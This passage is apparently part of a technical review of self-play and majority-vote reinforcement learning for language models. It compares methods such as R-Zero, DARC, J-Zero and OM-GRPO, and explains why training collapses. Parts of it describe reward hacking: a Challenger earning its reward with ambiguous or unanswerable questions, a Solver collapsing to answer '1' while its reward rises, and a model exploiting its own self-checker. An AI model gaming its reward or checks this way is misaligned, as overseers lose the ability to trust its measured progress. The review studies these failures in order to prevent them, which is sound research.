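The smallest model peaked after one round, the middle one (1.7B) after two and the largest after three. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the decline for longer. That is plausible, but they tested only three models, and the 1.7B model scored just 0.01 points higher in its second round than in its next-best round. They call the decline a collapse, although after four rounds every model still scored well above its starting point, and the two smaller ones had begun to recover slightly.

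The timing also varies between reruns. Qwen3-4B peaked after the first round in the D2Evo comparison, but after the second in a rerun reported in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). Wei and colleagues' version on Qwen3-8B peaked at 69.5 in round 3 and had fallen to 68.0 by round 7. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically levels off or declines after three rounds. The gains end early in all of these reports, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict when.

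Gemini's estimates of label accuracy for the 4B model are lower than GPT-4o's in all three rounds that both graded, by 8 points in the first and 14 in the third (49% versus 63%). Some of this gap may come from different samples of questions, but the label accuracy in the third round is still uncertain.

Huang and colleagues found no common label accuracy at which the decline begins, although worse labels are the obvious explanation for it. They point out that the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the labels that produced each model's best score. The labels that produced each model's first drop in score were 53.4% correct for the 0.6B model, 52.2% for the 1.7B model and 42.2% for the 4B model.

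Even with this correction, a single threshold doesn't fit. The 4B model improved on labels that were 48.8% correct, while the 1.7B model got worse on labels that were 52.2% correct. The 1.7B model then gained 1.24 points in round 4, when its labels were at their worst. Label accuracy also fell at nearly the same rate for all three models, so it can't explain why they peaked at different times. (Wrong labels don't all do the same amount of harm, as a later section explains.)

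Huang and colleagues suggest that a model training only on its own output may lose variety or amplify its own biases. Defective questions are another cause, and *Questioning the Questions* describes a direct test with two Solvers. One trained on 1,273 of R-Zero's questions, of which 766 were valid. The other trained on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions, changing their difficulty as little as possible. They scored similarly at first, but the Solver trained on the repaired set finished with a maths average of 49.91, against 46.54 for the other.

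### One model or two

When Huang and colleagues used a single 4B model for both roles, it peaked after one round and produced less accurate labels than the separate models in every round.

| Round | Separate models: score | Separate models: labels | Shared model: score | Shared model: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
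| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the worse labels to overconfidence, but the two versions also wrote different questions. If the shared model wrote more defective or difficult questions, its labels would be less accurate even without overconfidence. Having both models label the same questions would distinguish between these explanations.

### Can the Challenger follow a moving target?

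The Challenger learns to write questions for one Solver, which training then replaces with a better one. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) argue in *DARC* that this makes the whole process unstable. They reran R-Zero and tested the Solvers on questions from different rounds, using DeepSeek-V3.2's answers as the key. In a stable process, they reasoned, each new set of questions would be harder for every Solver, and each new Solver would do better on every set. Instead, the questions became harder in the third round, easier for all the Solvers in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth. Accuracy on matched pairs of Challenger and Solver averaged about 44%, with no trend toward 50%.

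The swings are good evidence that difficulty doesn't rise steadily. The 44% average is weaker evidence against R-Zero, because the Challenger is rewarded for questions on which half of the Solver's answers agree, whether or not those answers are correct. Even if every question met that target, average accuracy would be below 50% if some of the majority answers were wrong.

Fan and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the loop. The Solver has a single number for its ability, a, and each question has a single number for its difficulty, d. The Solver succeeds with probability

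1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

This equals 50% when difficulty matches ability, and the Challenger's objective is to get as close to 50% as possible. Training then raises the Solver's ability by a fixed amount. The theorem covers questions with a difficulty between the Solver's old and new abilities. For these, any small enough step that improves the Challenger's current objective makes its next objective worse.

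Suppose the Solver's ability is 0 and the question difficulty is 0.2. The Solver succeeds 45% of the time, so the Challenger should write slightly easier questions. If the Solver's ability then rises to 0.5, it succeeds on the same questions 57% of the time, and the Challenger should write harder ones. If the Challenger had already lowered the difficulty to 0.1, the Solver would succeed 60% of the time, which is further from the Challenger's target than the 57% it would have had without the change.

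The theorem doesn't establish Fan and colleagues' conclusion that stable training is difficult unless the Solver learns very slowly. It applies only when the difficulty lies between the Solver's ability before an update and its ability after, so the Challenger's error is smaller than a single Solver step. At a difficulty of 0.8, the success rate would be 31% before the update and 43% after it, and the Challenger should write easier questions in both cases. Even when an update reverses the direction in which the Challenger should adjust difficulty, the Challenger gets new feedback at the start of the next round and can change direction then.

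In the same model, question difficulty lags behind the Solver's ability, but the lag stays bounded over many rounds. Suppose ability rises by 0.5 each round and the Challenger closes only half of the gap between difficulty and ability before the Solver trains again. The gap after each Solver update grows from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, where the success rate is 73%. The questions stay somewhat too easy, but they get harder at the same pace as the Solver improves.

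This lag doesn't match Fan and colleagues' results either, because a Challenger that trails an improving Solver should produce success rates above 50%, and theirs averaged 44%. The toy model also leaves out wrong labels, defective questions and random sampling, any of which could produce the swings in difficulty. R-Zero's design does have the drawback that the right difficulty shifts as the Solver improves, but the theorem doesn't show that this shift causes the decline.

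### Fixed targets and better-informed labels

DARC removes the moving target by training the Challenger once, before the Solver. The Challenger reads a document and receives a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, for an easy, medium or hard question. The untrained model then answers the question eight times without seeing the document. If D is the share of correct answers and τ is the target, the Challenger's reward is

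1 − |D − τ|,

or −1 if a separate model judges that the question isn't based on the document. Because the model that answers never changes, neither does the meaning of an easy or hard question.

After this training, the frozen Challenger writes up to 60,000 questions, and the Solver works through them once, from easy to hard. To label each question, the Solver first answers it eight times with the source document in view, and the majority answer becomes the label if at least 30% of the answers agree. The Solver then has to reach that answer without the document. If the document shows the calculations for a restaurant bill, for example, the Solver could check those steps when it makes the label.

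The table shows averages over nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks. SPICE's Challenger adapts to the current Solver, unlike DARC's. General-Reasoner trained on about 230,000 questions with human annotations.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
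| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 | – |

DARC beat R-Zero by 2.6 to 5.4 points, and its score on held-out questions rose throughout training. The comparison with SPICE is more informative about fixed targets because Fan and colleagues ran SPICE with the same documents and prompts. DARC beat SPICE by 2.0 to 2.4 points, though this margin includes the effect of DARC's different labels.

DARC's ablations support the same conclusion. On Qwen3-4B, its maths average was 66.7. This fell to 65.0 with ordinary majority labels, 65.5 with an untrained model writing the questions, and 65.3 with easy questions only. All of these are still about four points above R-Zero's 61.1, so most of DARC's advantage in maths must come from something these versions share, such as the documents or the much larger number of questions.

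The document helped surprisingly little with the labels. Fan and colleagues compared answers with and without it on questions where the two differed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer with the document won only 50.9% of the time, and only 39.2% when the document was longer than about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The hard questions are also open to doubt, because the Solver answers by choosing a letter, and random guessing among five options would give a 20% success rate.

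One of DARC's results suggests that questions may not have to keep pace with a particular Solver. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions written for the 4B model, and its maths average reached 70.9, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached on questions written for it. Several other models also did best on the easy questions, worse on the medium ones and worst on the hard ones. A broad range of difficulty may therefore be enough, at least for one pass through a large set of questions. The order of the questions mainly affected training speed. The Solver reached the same validation score in 24 updates when it started with easy questions and in 32 when the order was random.

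### Improvement without harder questions

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PasoDoble, a system in which the Solver improved although the questions did not get harder. The Challenger reads an excerpt from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question and its answer. The Solver makes six attempts, and p is the share that match the Challenger's answer. The main part of the Challenger's reward is 1.1 − p, but the reward drops to zero if p is 0.2 or less, so two matches out of six earn the most. A smaller bonus encourages variety.

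The questions' rated difficulty changed little over the first 200 updates, although one would expect this reward to make them harder as the Solver improves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 100 questions from each of several points in that period on a five-level difficulty scale. The average stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2 when the Challenger wrote questions with the texts, and fell from about 2.9 to 2.7 when it wrote them without the texts. The researchers suspect the Challenger moved away from hard questions because those often earned nothing. The Solver, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, still rose from 44.5% to 68.5% on MATH-500 when it trained with the texts.

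Training the Challenger still helped, since freezing it lowered the average maths score by 2.2 points for the 1.7B model and 4.4 points for a 4B model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to a frozen Challenger's questions stagnating in difficulty and variety, but by their own ratings, difficulty changes little even when the Challenger trains. Better-formed questions are a more likely explanation. Over 200 updates, the share of the Challenger's attempts that produced a usable question rose from about 15% to over 35%, and the share of its answers that GPT-5-mini accepted rose from 50% to 59%.

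These ratings measure how hard GPT-5-mini judges a question to be, not how often the Solver fails. A question could become harder for the Solver without moving up a level. PasoDoble also had more outside help than R-Zero, including the texts and, for each role, 2,000 examples that GPT-5-mini had checked. Even so, its gains levelled off after a few hundred updates.

A comparison within this system supports using separate models for the two roles. When a single 1.7B model played both, its final average was 35.1, compared with 38.3 for separate models, even though it had started about two points higher.

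### Ten rounds with a Judge that learns

J-Zero has the longest run of improvement among these systems. Chu and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a third model, the Judge, which scores each response between 0 and 1. The Solver's reward is this score, and the Challenger's is 1 minus the Solver's average score, with R-Zero's penalty for repetition. This pushes the Challenger toward tasks the Solver does badly, but the Solver trains only on those where its scores vary most. Most of the tasks are open-ended requests, such as writing an email or planning a trip, for which a vote over final answers wouldn't work.

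The Judge also trains in every round, on pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In half of the pairs, the Solver's response should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer. In the other half, the response that the models built by splitting the task into parts should be better. Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. The Solver's response won 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The response built from parts won 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on.

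On Qwen3-4B, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. The table compares their best results and includes a version of J-Zero in which the Judge never changed. The first column of scores covers maths, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second covers open-ended tasks.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
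| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with the frozen Judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues explain that the Solver had improved to the point where the Judge's scores no longer separated good responses from bad ones. An evaluator that doesn't improve can therefore stop progress even if the tasks keep getting harder. R-Zero has a related problem, because its labels are only as good as the Solver's majority answers.

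The frozen version still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable tasks, about two thirds of J-Zero's total advantage there. The Judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, so it brings in outside knowledge. Much of J-Zero's advantage may come from that knowledge or from J-Zero's wider range of tasks. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B, where J-Zero raised the checkable average from 44.1 to 46.0 and the open-ended average from 17.0 to 17.3.

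Chu and colleagues believe that J-Zero's tasks became harder, and that this explains why the Solver's lead over the Challenger shrank. But they didn't test a fixed Solver on tasks from different rounds, as Huang and colleagues did. Ten rounds of improvement show that the tasks remained useful, but tasks can remain useful without becoming steadily harder.

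## What happens to the Solver when the majority answer is wrong?

A wrong majority answer trains the Solver to repeat the mistake on that question. The damage to its other answers can be small, because each update combines many questions and their errors may cancel out. But in longer runs, the errors can build up until the Solver gives the same answer to almost every question. How soon this happens depends on the model, the questions and whether the wrong majority answers all change the model in similar ways.

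### The effect on one question

Suppose ten attempts at the restaurant bill give 96 five times, 108 three times and two other amounts once each. The most common answer, 96, leaves out the appetizer, but those five attempts get a reward of 1 and the three that correctly give 108 get 0, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong.

Rad and colleagues describe the quality of a reward with one number:

J = share of correct rollouts that earn 1 − share of wrong rollouts that earn 1.

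A perfect answer key has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. In their simplified model of GRPO, the accuracy p on a question changes at a rate proportional to

J · [p(1 − p)]² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, accuracy eventually approaches 100%, and errors in the reward only slow it down. If J is below zero, accuracy falls toward zero.

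Rad and colleagues tested this threshold by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

On a single question, a majority vote is a perfect reward, with J equal to 1, if the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong, the vote is harmful because only wrong rollouts are rewarded, which makes J negative. In the example, five of the seven wrong rollouts earn 1 and none of the three correct ones do, so J is about −0.71. If the Solver practised only this question, it would learn to answer 96 every time.

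In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues prove a similar result for majority voting. If the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on the model's confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

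Majority-vote rewards can make a model lose rare correct answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on benchmark questions with these rewards. Before training, it solved 7 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards it solved only two, but it solved both on every attempt. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, even though it no longer solved five problems that it had sometimes solved before.

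### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The Solver normally learns from many questions at once. Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own rollouts contribute to the change in the model's answers to it. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the contribution was less than 1% on all three models they tested. A wrong label for the restaurant bill therefore has little effect on the Solver's next attempt at that bill compared with the other questions in the batch.

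In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that the model solved on only some attempts. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. For example, if most of the batch rewards careful addition, the Solver can get better at adding up the bill even though that question is wrongly labeled 96.

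They split the majority-vote update into two parts by comparing it with the update from an answer key:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × answer-key update + misdirection.

The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the useful update that is missing from the vote-based update. Shrinkage works much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the answer-key update, so it changes what the model learns.

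Random errors cause only shrinkage on average. Suppose a program flips each correct reward with probability ε. A correct rollout then earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the difference between them falls from 1 to

(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

This is also the value of J. The average update shrinks by the same factor, but its direction doesn't change. This result is exact when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If 20% of the rewards are wrong at random, the average update is 60% of its original size.

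Each batch also pushes the model in random wrong directions, but this matters less in larger batches. If 100 questions each push the model one unit in the same direction, the total is 100 units. If they push in unrelated directions, the total is only about 10 units, the square root of 100. With 400 questions, the totals are 400 and about 20. But errors that share a direction grow as fast as the useful signal, so they matter just as much in a larger batch.

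Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards for a fixed set of rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same number based on length, penalising the longest correct rollouts and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how well the average update matched the direction of the answer-key update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

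| Share of rollouts with the wrong reward | Random errors | Errors that follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With a 30% error rate, the model would have moved slightly away from correct reasoning if the errors all favoured short answers. Random errors at the same rate left the direction unchanged.

Majority votes behaved like the random errors. They gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of rollouts, and the direction match was 0.997. It was also close to 1 on the other four models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families. On Qwen3-4B, errors from different questions were 30 to 60 times less aligned with each other than the answer-key updates were.

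The 7.5% is a share of rollouts, and the share of questions with a wrong label can be much higher. When Qwen3-4B began training, its majority answer was correct on only about a third of the questions. Many of the wrong answers probably won with few votes. If the wrong answer, 96, wins with three votes out of 16 and no rollout gives the correct answer, 108, only those three rollouts get the wrong reward.

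### What the answer key still adds

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with an answer key. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Measure | Gain with majority votes | Gain with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

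Training the model on its own majority votes produced about 90% of the improvement in single attempts but only about a quarter of the improvement in voted answers. The model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more often.

The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, and majority-vote training corrected 13 of them. Chance variation in the vote would have corrected about five. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so practice on other questions must have helped. The proof by He and colleagues can't explain these corrections because it assumes that the majority answer never changes.

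The answer key produced a better model even though the two kinds of update pointed in nearly the same direction, and the reason isn't obvious. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. Errors in successive updates are slightly related, which may partly explain it. Over nine steps, the average match between the errors in two different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the answer-key updates and 0.001 for a random reward. Although 0.03 is small, errors that point partly in the same direction add up over a long training run.

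The runs lasted only 26 steps, so the evidence that the errors are harmless covers only the early part of training. Wilson and colleagues also trained only one model, and they point out that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

### Wrong labels at half agreement

Wilson and colleagues used existing maths problems and didn't select those on which half of a model's answers agree. The Challenger's reward favours such questions, and a wrong label on them affects many more rollouts than one on the problems Wilson and colleagues used.

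If half of a question's rollouts give a wrong majority answer, at least 50% of the rewards are wrong, because those rollouts and any correct ones all get the wrong reward. If the other half are all correct, every reward is wrong. In R-Zero's third round, GPT-4o accepted 63% of the majority answers. If half of the rollouts had given the majority answer on every question, at least 18% of all rollouts would have had the wrong reward, more than twice the 7.5% in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

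A rough calculation shows when such labels would do more harm than good. Suppose every question has half agreement and they all exercise the same skill. The push toward correct answers is proportional to the covariance between reward and correctness, which is positive when correct rollouts tend to earn more. The covariance is 0.25 for a question with a correct majority answer. For a question with a wrong one, it is −0.5p, where p is the Solver's true accuracy on that question. The two effects balance when the share of correct labels is

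p / (p + 0.5).

If the Solver is right 30% of the time on the questions it mislabels, training improves accuracy as long as more than 37.5% of the labels are correct. If it is right only 10% of the time on those questions, the threshold falls to 17%, because training has few correct rollouts to discourage. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues found no common label accuracy at which R-Zero began to decline. The calculation is optimistic, though, because it leaves out any direction the errors share.

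An answer key gives no training signal on a question the Solver never solves, but a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison left out questions on which every rollout had the same true reward (92 of the 256 in one batch). Adding them back increased the misdirection from 43% to 75% of the size of the answer-key update. The estimated direction match for very large batches stayed near 1 (0.985), so these errors also seemed largely unrelated to one another. But questions the Solver never solves can pass R-Zero's filter, and its batches may contain more of them.

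R-Zero also fixes its labels before each round of Solver training, and old labels can be less useful. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Wilson and colleagues compared labels from the current model with labels from the original one. The two sets were almost equally accurate (35% and 33% correct), but the current model's labels provided 98% of the useful part of the update, compared with 63% for the original model's.

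### When every answer becomes the same

Training on majority votes can fail badly in longer runs. In one of Ye and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer "1" to almost every maths problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. Meanwhile, its average reward, which included a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.35 to almost 2.00.

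The model could give a wrong answer without changing most of its reasoning. In one example, it worked out that a graph had vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1 and correctly added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. When the answer 1 wins the vote on one question, the update makes 1 more likely as a final answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, 1 also becomes slightly more likely on other questions and can then win more votes there. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is also much smaller for changing the final answer, which is only a few words long, than for changing a whole line of reasoning. In their measurements, the model's final answers moved away from the reference model much faster than its reasoning did.

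Once every rollout gives the same answer, all the advantages are zero, so training can't correct the answer if it's wrong. Ye and colleagues prove that this state is stable. Their proof treats parts of the model in isolation, so it shows how a collapse can sustain itself but not that every run must end in one.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar collapse on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first with majority-vote rewards, then converged toward a single output after about 500 steps. Of the models they trained this way, only those specialised in mathematics kept their gains.

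A stronger model can delay the decline without avoiding it. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for ten passes through 7,500 maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. The decline was much milder than the smaller model's, and the larger model didn't end up giving the same answer to every question.

### When does the decline begin?

To study when training collapses, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-17k. Training with majority votes initially matched, and sometimes beat, training with real answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They adjusted the sampling temperature, batch settings, number of rollouts and penalty for changing the model, but nearly every combination eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions.

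How long training stayed stable depended heavily on the starting model. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a related model already trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout the run. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with further training on worked examples lasted longer. He and colleagues attribute these differences to how often a model's preferred answers are correct before training.

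He and colleagues suggest using the timing of the collapse to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. With settings that speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with real answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the computation. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key, so detecting it by that definition requires the key.

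The size of the training set also mattered, but in an unexpected direction. Every run in the table had 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so runs with smaller sets repeated each question more often.

| Different questions | Average passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
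| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |

He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds. The runs with 32 questions never collapsed, and those with 512 always did.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition causes the collapse. Wilson et al. expect errors to accumulate when a model repeats questions, but the model was stable after 600 passes through 32 questions and declined after little more than one pass through 16,384. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. Another likely reason is that the model soon answers all 32 questions unanimously, which leaves no training signal to worsen the model further, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers differ.

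One run used 32 questions chosen so that almost all of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers to these questions was correct. Even so, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved, and the model didn't collapse. This is strong evidence that wrong labels don't always damage performance on other questions, but weaker evidence that the model learned mathematics from them, because some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format.

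### Why some studies find little harm and others find collapse

The studies that find little harm and those that find collapse mostly looked at different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps on questions the model hadn't seen. Ye and colleagues' standard runs lasted about 350 steps and went through the same problems six times, at three times the learning rate. Fresh questions may help, but He and colleagues' results with 16,384 problems suggest they don't protect a model for long.

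The kind of error can also change during a run. At first, the wrong majority answers come from unrelated mistakes, such as forgetting an appetizer in one problem and misreading a triangle in another, so the resulting updates mostly cancel. Later, the model may develop a habit of answering 1, which pushes it in the same direction on every question where 1 wins the vote. Like the length rule in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, this is a shared error, so larger batches don't remove it. Wilson and colleagues didn't follow a run all the way to collapse, so this account of the change is plausible but unproven.

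An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports the idea that feedback matters more than the number of wrong labels. They started with problems that each model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. For some problems, they replaced the correct label with the model's most common wrong answer. A wrong majority vote would often produce the same label, but these labels stayed fixed throughout training.

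Most models performed about as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with correct ones. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models started to do worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which their original training probably covered less.

Yet several of these models failed when Rahman and colleagues replaced the fixed labels with majority votes. A fixed label of 96 still penalises the Solver for answering 1, whereas a majority-vote label changes to 1 as soon as that becomes the most common answer. This suggests that labels which follow the model's answers are more dangerous than wrong labels that stay fixed, although the comparison is imperfect because the fixed-label runs used 2,048 questions and the majority-vote runs used 1,024.

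More rollouts don't solve this problem. Ye and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 64 rollouts per question in a version of their method designed to resist collapse. The average scores were 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4, and training took five times as long with 64 rollouts as with 8. This fits Wang and colleagues' analysis, in which extra rollouts reduce the number of votes that go wrong by chance but can't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer.

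### Hiding the final answer from the update

Ye and colleagues break the feedback loop by leaving the words of the final answer out of the update. The program still compares final answers to calculate the reward. If 108 wins the vote, training makes the calculations that led to it more likely without directly making "108" more likely.

The full method, OM-GRPO, makes two other changes. Each rollout earns a reward equal to the share of answers that match its own, so an answer with 30% of the votes earns more than one with 10%. The model also reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds votes without requiring complete new rollouts.

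The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in maths, programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO without the paired comparisons | Full OM-GRPO | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

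The full method scored within 0.7 points of training with the answer key on every model. Its advantage over majority voting was only 0.3 points on Llama, but the table understates the benefit because, for methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the best score before the collapse, which is hard to identify when training without answers. On Qwen3-14B, the full method peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%, while majority voting fell nearly five points from its peak. When they removed the mask but kept the other changes, the model collapsed again.

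Partial masking can also work. Training remained stable when the final answer received 25% of the normal update, slowly got worse at 50%, and collapsed quickly at 75%. These results support Ye and colleagues' explanation, since training collapsed faster as they restored more of the direct update to the final answer.

Even with the mask, the model can learn faulty reasoning from a wrong majority answer. If 96 wins the vote on the restaurant bill, the model no longer learns to write "96" directly, but it still learns to leave out the appetizer. The mask mainly removes an easy way for one answer to spread to unrelated questions. The remaining errors are in the reasoning, and they are more likely to differ from question to question and cancel out.

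### Preparing the model and checking its answers

Some models need better preparation before they can learn from their own votes. Rahman and colleagues found that the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B didn't improve with majority-vote rewards. They then trained the original model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and taught it to imitate detailed solutions to 43,500 problems. After this preparation, majority-vote training improved its results in maths and science. It didn't do so when the model had imitated only the final solutions, without the detailed reasoning.

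Rahman and colleagues think the important difference is whether the reasoning supports the answer. They checked this with another language model and found that Llama often reached correct maths answers through steps that didn't justify them. Rewarding those rollouts can teach the model to memorise answers. The worked solutions increased the share of rollouts in which the reasoning supported the answer.

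For some tasks, the model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own solution was correct, and that judgement became the reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checker, but they later recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. This approach suits arithmetic puzzles better than word problems like the restaurant bill, because a model that leaves out the appetizer when solving the problem may leave it out again when checking.

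### Buying correct answers for some questions

People could also supply correct answers for a small part of the training set and leave the rest to majority votes. Rahman and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how many they would need. If a model can tolerate 30% wrong labels and its votes are wrong on 37% of the questions, people would have to label about 19% of the questions, chosen at random. If they could find the wrong majority answers, correcting 7% of the questions would be enough. The estimate is rough because the 30% comes from labels that stayed fixed during training.

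The agreement share is a poor way to find questions with wrong majority answers, since a wrong answer can win with any share of the votes. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest looking for mistakes that affect many questions. For example, if 1 becomes the majority answer to many unrelated problems, correcting a few of them would discourage the Solver from answering 1 to the others too. An isolated mistake is less urgent because the rest of the batch will probably outweigh it.

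Correct labels also can't help once the model has fully collapsed. If every rollout answers 1 and the true answer is 108, grading with correct labels gives every rollout a reward of 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

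## Can the Challenger earn the reward with questions that teach nothing?

The Challenger can earn the uncertainty reward with questions that teach nothing, because the reward depends only on how often the Solver's answers agree. A question with two reasonable readings can split the answers without being hard. The Challenger can also split them by repeating one kind of task, such as multiplication with longer and longer numbers, or by rewording an old problem. GRPO makes any high-scoring question more likely, so training can move the Challenger toward such questions without any plan to cheat.

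The clearest protection is a program that tests each question directly, for example by running code. For questions written in words, researchers use weaker checks, most of which use information from outside the two models.

### Questions with two readings

*R-Diverse*, which describes a version of R-Zero that penalises repeated skills, includes a generated question about a mayor who gives each of 20 houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors". The task is to count the ways to do this if no two neighbouring houses may share a colour. If "unique" means that every house has a different colour, the answer is 0 because there are only ten colours for 20 houses. If only neighbours have to differ, there are ten choices for the first house and nine for each later one, so the answer is 10 × 9¹⁹. If the Solver reads the question each way half the time, the Challenger can earn the full reward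 even though neither calculation is hard.

Other questions have no answer. *R-Diverse* gives examples of how questions become more sophisticated over five rounds. One of them calls a number n "super-divisible" if φ(n) leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n, where φ(n) is the count of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. No number is super-divisible, because 1 divides every number and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so the Solver can only guess.

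R-Zero's agreement filter can make this problem worse as the Solver improves. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions are ambiguous and always split the Solver's answers evenly. At first, the Solver has 50% agreement on the 90 clear questions too, so the filter accepts 89% of both kinds. A tenth of the training set is then ambiguous. Once agreement on the clear questions reaches 90%, the filter accepts only 7% of them, and ambiguous questions make up 59% of the training set, although the Challenger hasn't changed. This may be why, in *Questioning the Questions*, a smaller share of R-Zero's fifth-round questions were valid after filtering than before.

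Asking for harder questions also tends to produce more defective ones. In *D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an untrained model wrote questions based on real ones, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the new questions were usable. The usable share fell as the real questions got harder.

The same thing happens with questions about images. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, trained vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to write and answer such questions. Without extra controls, more and more of the questions contained errors of meaning, had little to do with the image or were invalid. Xu and colleagues' remedy is a validity score in the Challenger's reward:

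reward = min(p, 1 − p) + λ₁ · v + λ₂ · b.

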